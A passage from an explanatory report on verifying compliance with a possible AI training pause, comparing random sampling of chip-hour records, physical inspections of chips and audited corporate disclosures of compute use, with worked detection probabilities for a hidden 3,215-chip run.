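Here the auditor samples records of work instead of chips. Suppose each record covers one chip for one hour. A million chips produce 2.16 billion records in 90 days, and the 3,215-chip run accounts for 6.9 million of them. The share is still 0.32 percent, so the auditor again needs about 930 records. Repeating that work takes only 39 chip-days, which costs less than $700 at the price above. The secure facility and the taps would each cost far more. The design is also at an early stage, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* asks readers to look for weaknesses on paper before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.

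Physical sampling can begin before chips have trustworthy logs. Inspectors can check that chips are where they should be and that nobody has altered them. Baker recommends doing both checks on random samples, at short notice and at random times. He also suggests that facilities hold every chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Otherwise, an operator could claim to have just shipped out whichever chip the inspectors asked to see.

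David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that without working technical tools, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to run again.

It therefore makes sense to start with physical samples and add remote reports as the hardware improves. The main benefit of remote reports is that they could reveal a run in days. An agency that stopped its visits once it had the reports would be trusting the operator's own machines and would face many more false alarms. If one innocent record in 10,000 looks suspicious, each round of reports from ten million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms.

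### Audited disclosures of compute use

The newest alternative starts with a company's accounts instead of its chips. Lifland proposed audited disclosures in November 2026, and a week later *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how they could work.

The company would log every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, the code, the data and links to any other jobs they started. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the proposal's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on research that makes AI more capable, 19 percent on customers and 4 percent on other research, while 7 percent is idle. These records are meant to let companies prove that they have moved computing power away from capabilities research.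 In a version posted the next day on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping such research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, and a third-party auditor would verify the whole disclosure. The projects would be drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used, which is equivalent to picking random chip-hours and looking up which project each one belonged to. A large project is therefore more likely to be drawn than a small one, and a company gains nothing by splitting a suspicious project into a hundred pieces.

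Thirty draws are likely to catch a large run because they come from a small part of the stock. Suppose the company has a million H100s and passes off a forbidden run on 3,215 of them as harmless research. If that category covers 40,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total, the run makes up 8 percent of it. Thirty draws would include at least one of the run's chips 92 percent of the time, and a 90-day run would go through six disclosures. Finding the same run by drawing from the whole facility would take hundreds of draws. If the company expanded harmless research to 11 percent of its chips, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, one disclosure would catch the run 59 percent of the time and six would catch it 99.5 percent of the time.

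A company that knew this would hide the run in another category. Work for customers is an obvious choice, because the log would contain no transcripts for customers whose data the company has promised not to keep. Auditors would have to sample those categories too, which would bring the sample back up to about 930 chip-hours for the whole company. They would also have to recognize the run from its description. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with legal penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or that employees might run a scheme without the leadership knowing.

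Lifland divides the auditors' job into confirming that the computing power they can see was used as claimed, and confirming that there is none they can't see. Sampling job records helps only with the first task. To rule out unseen computing power, somebody has to check the list of chips, so audited disclosures would also need physical inspections.

The disclosures are also much less precise than a compute threshold requires. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing power, the method is accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research uses 64 percent or 20 percent of that power. But in a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which at 40 percent utilization could complete 18 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.
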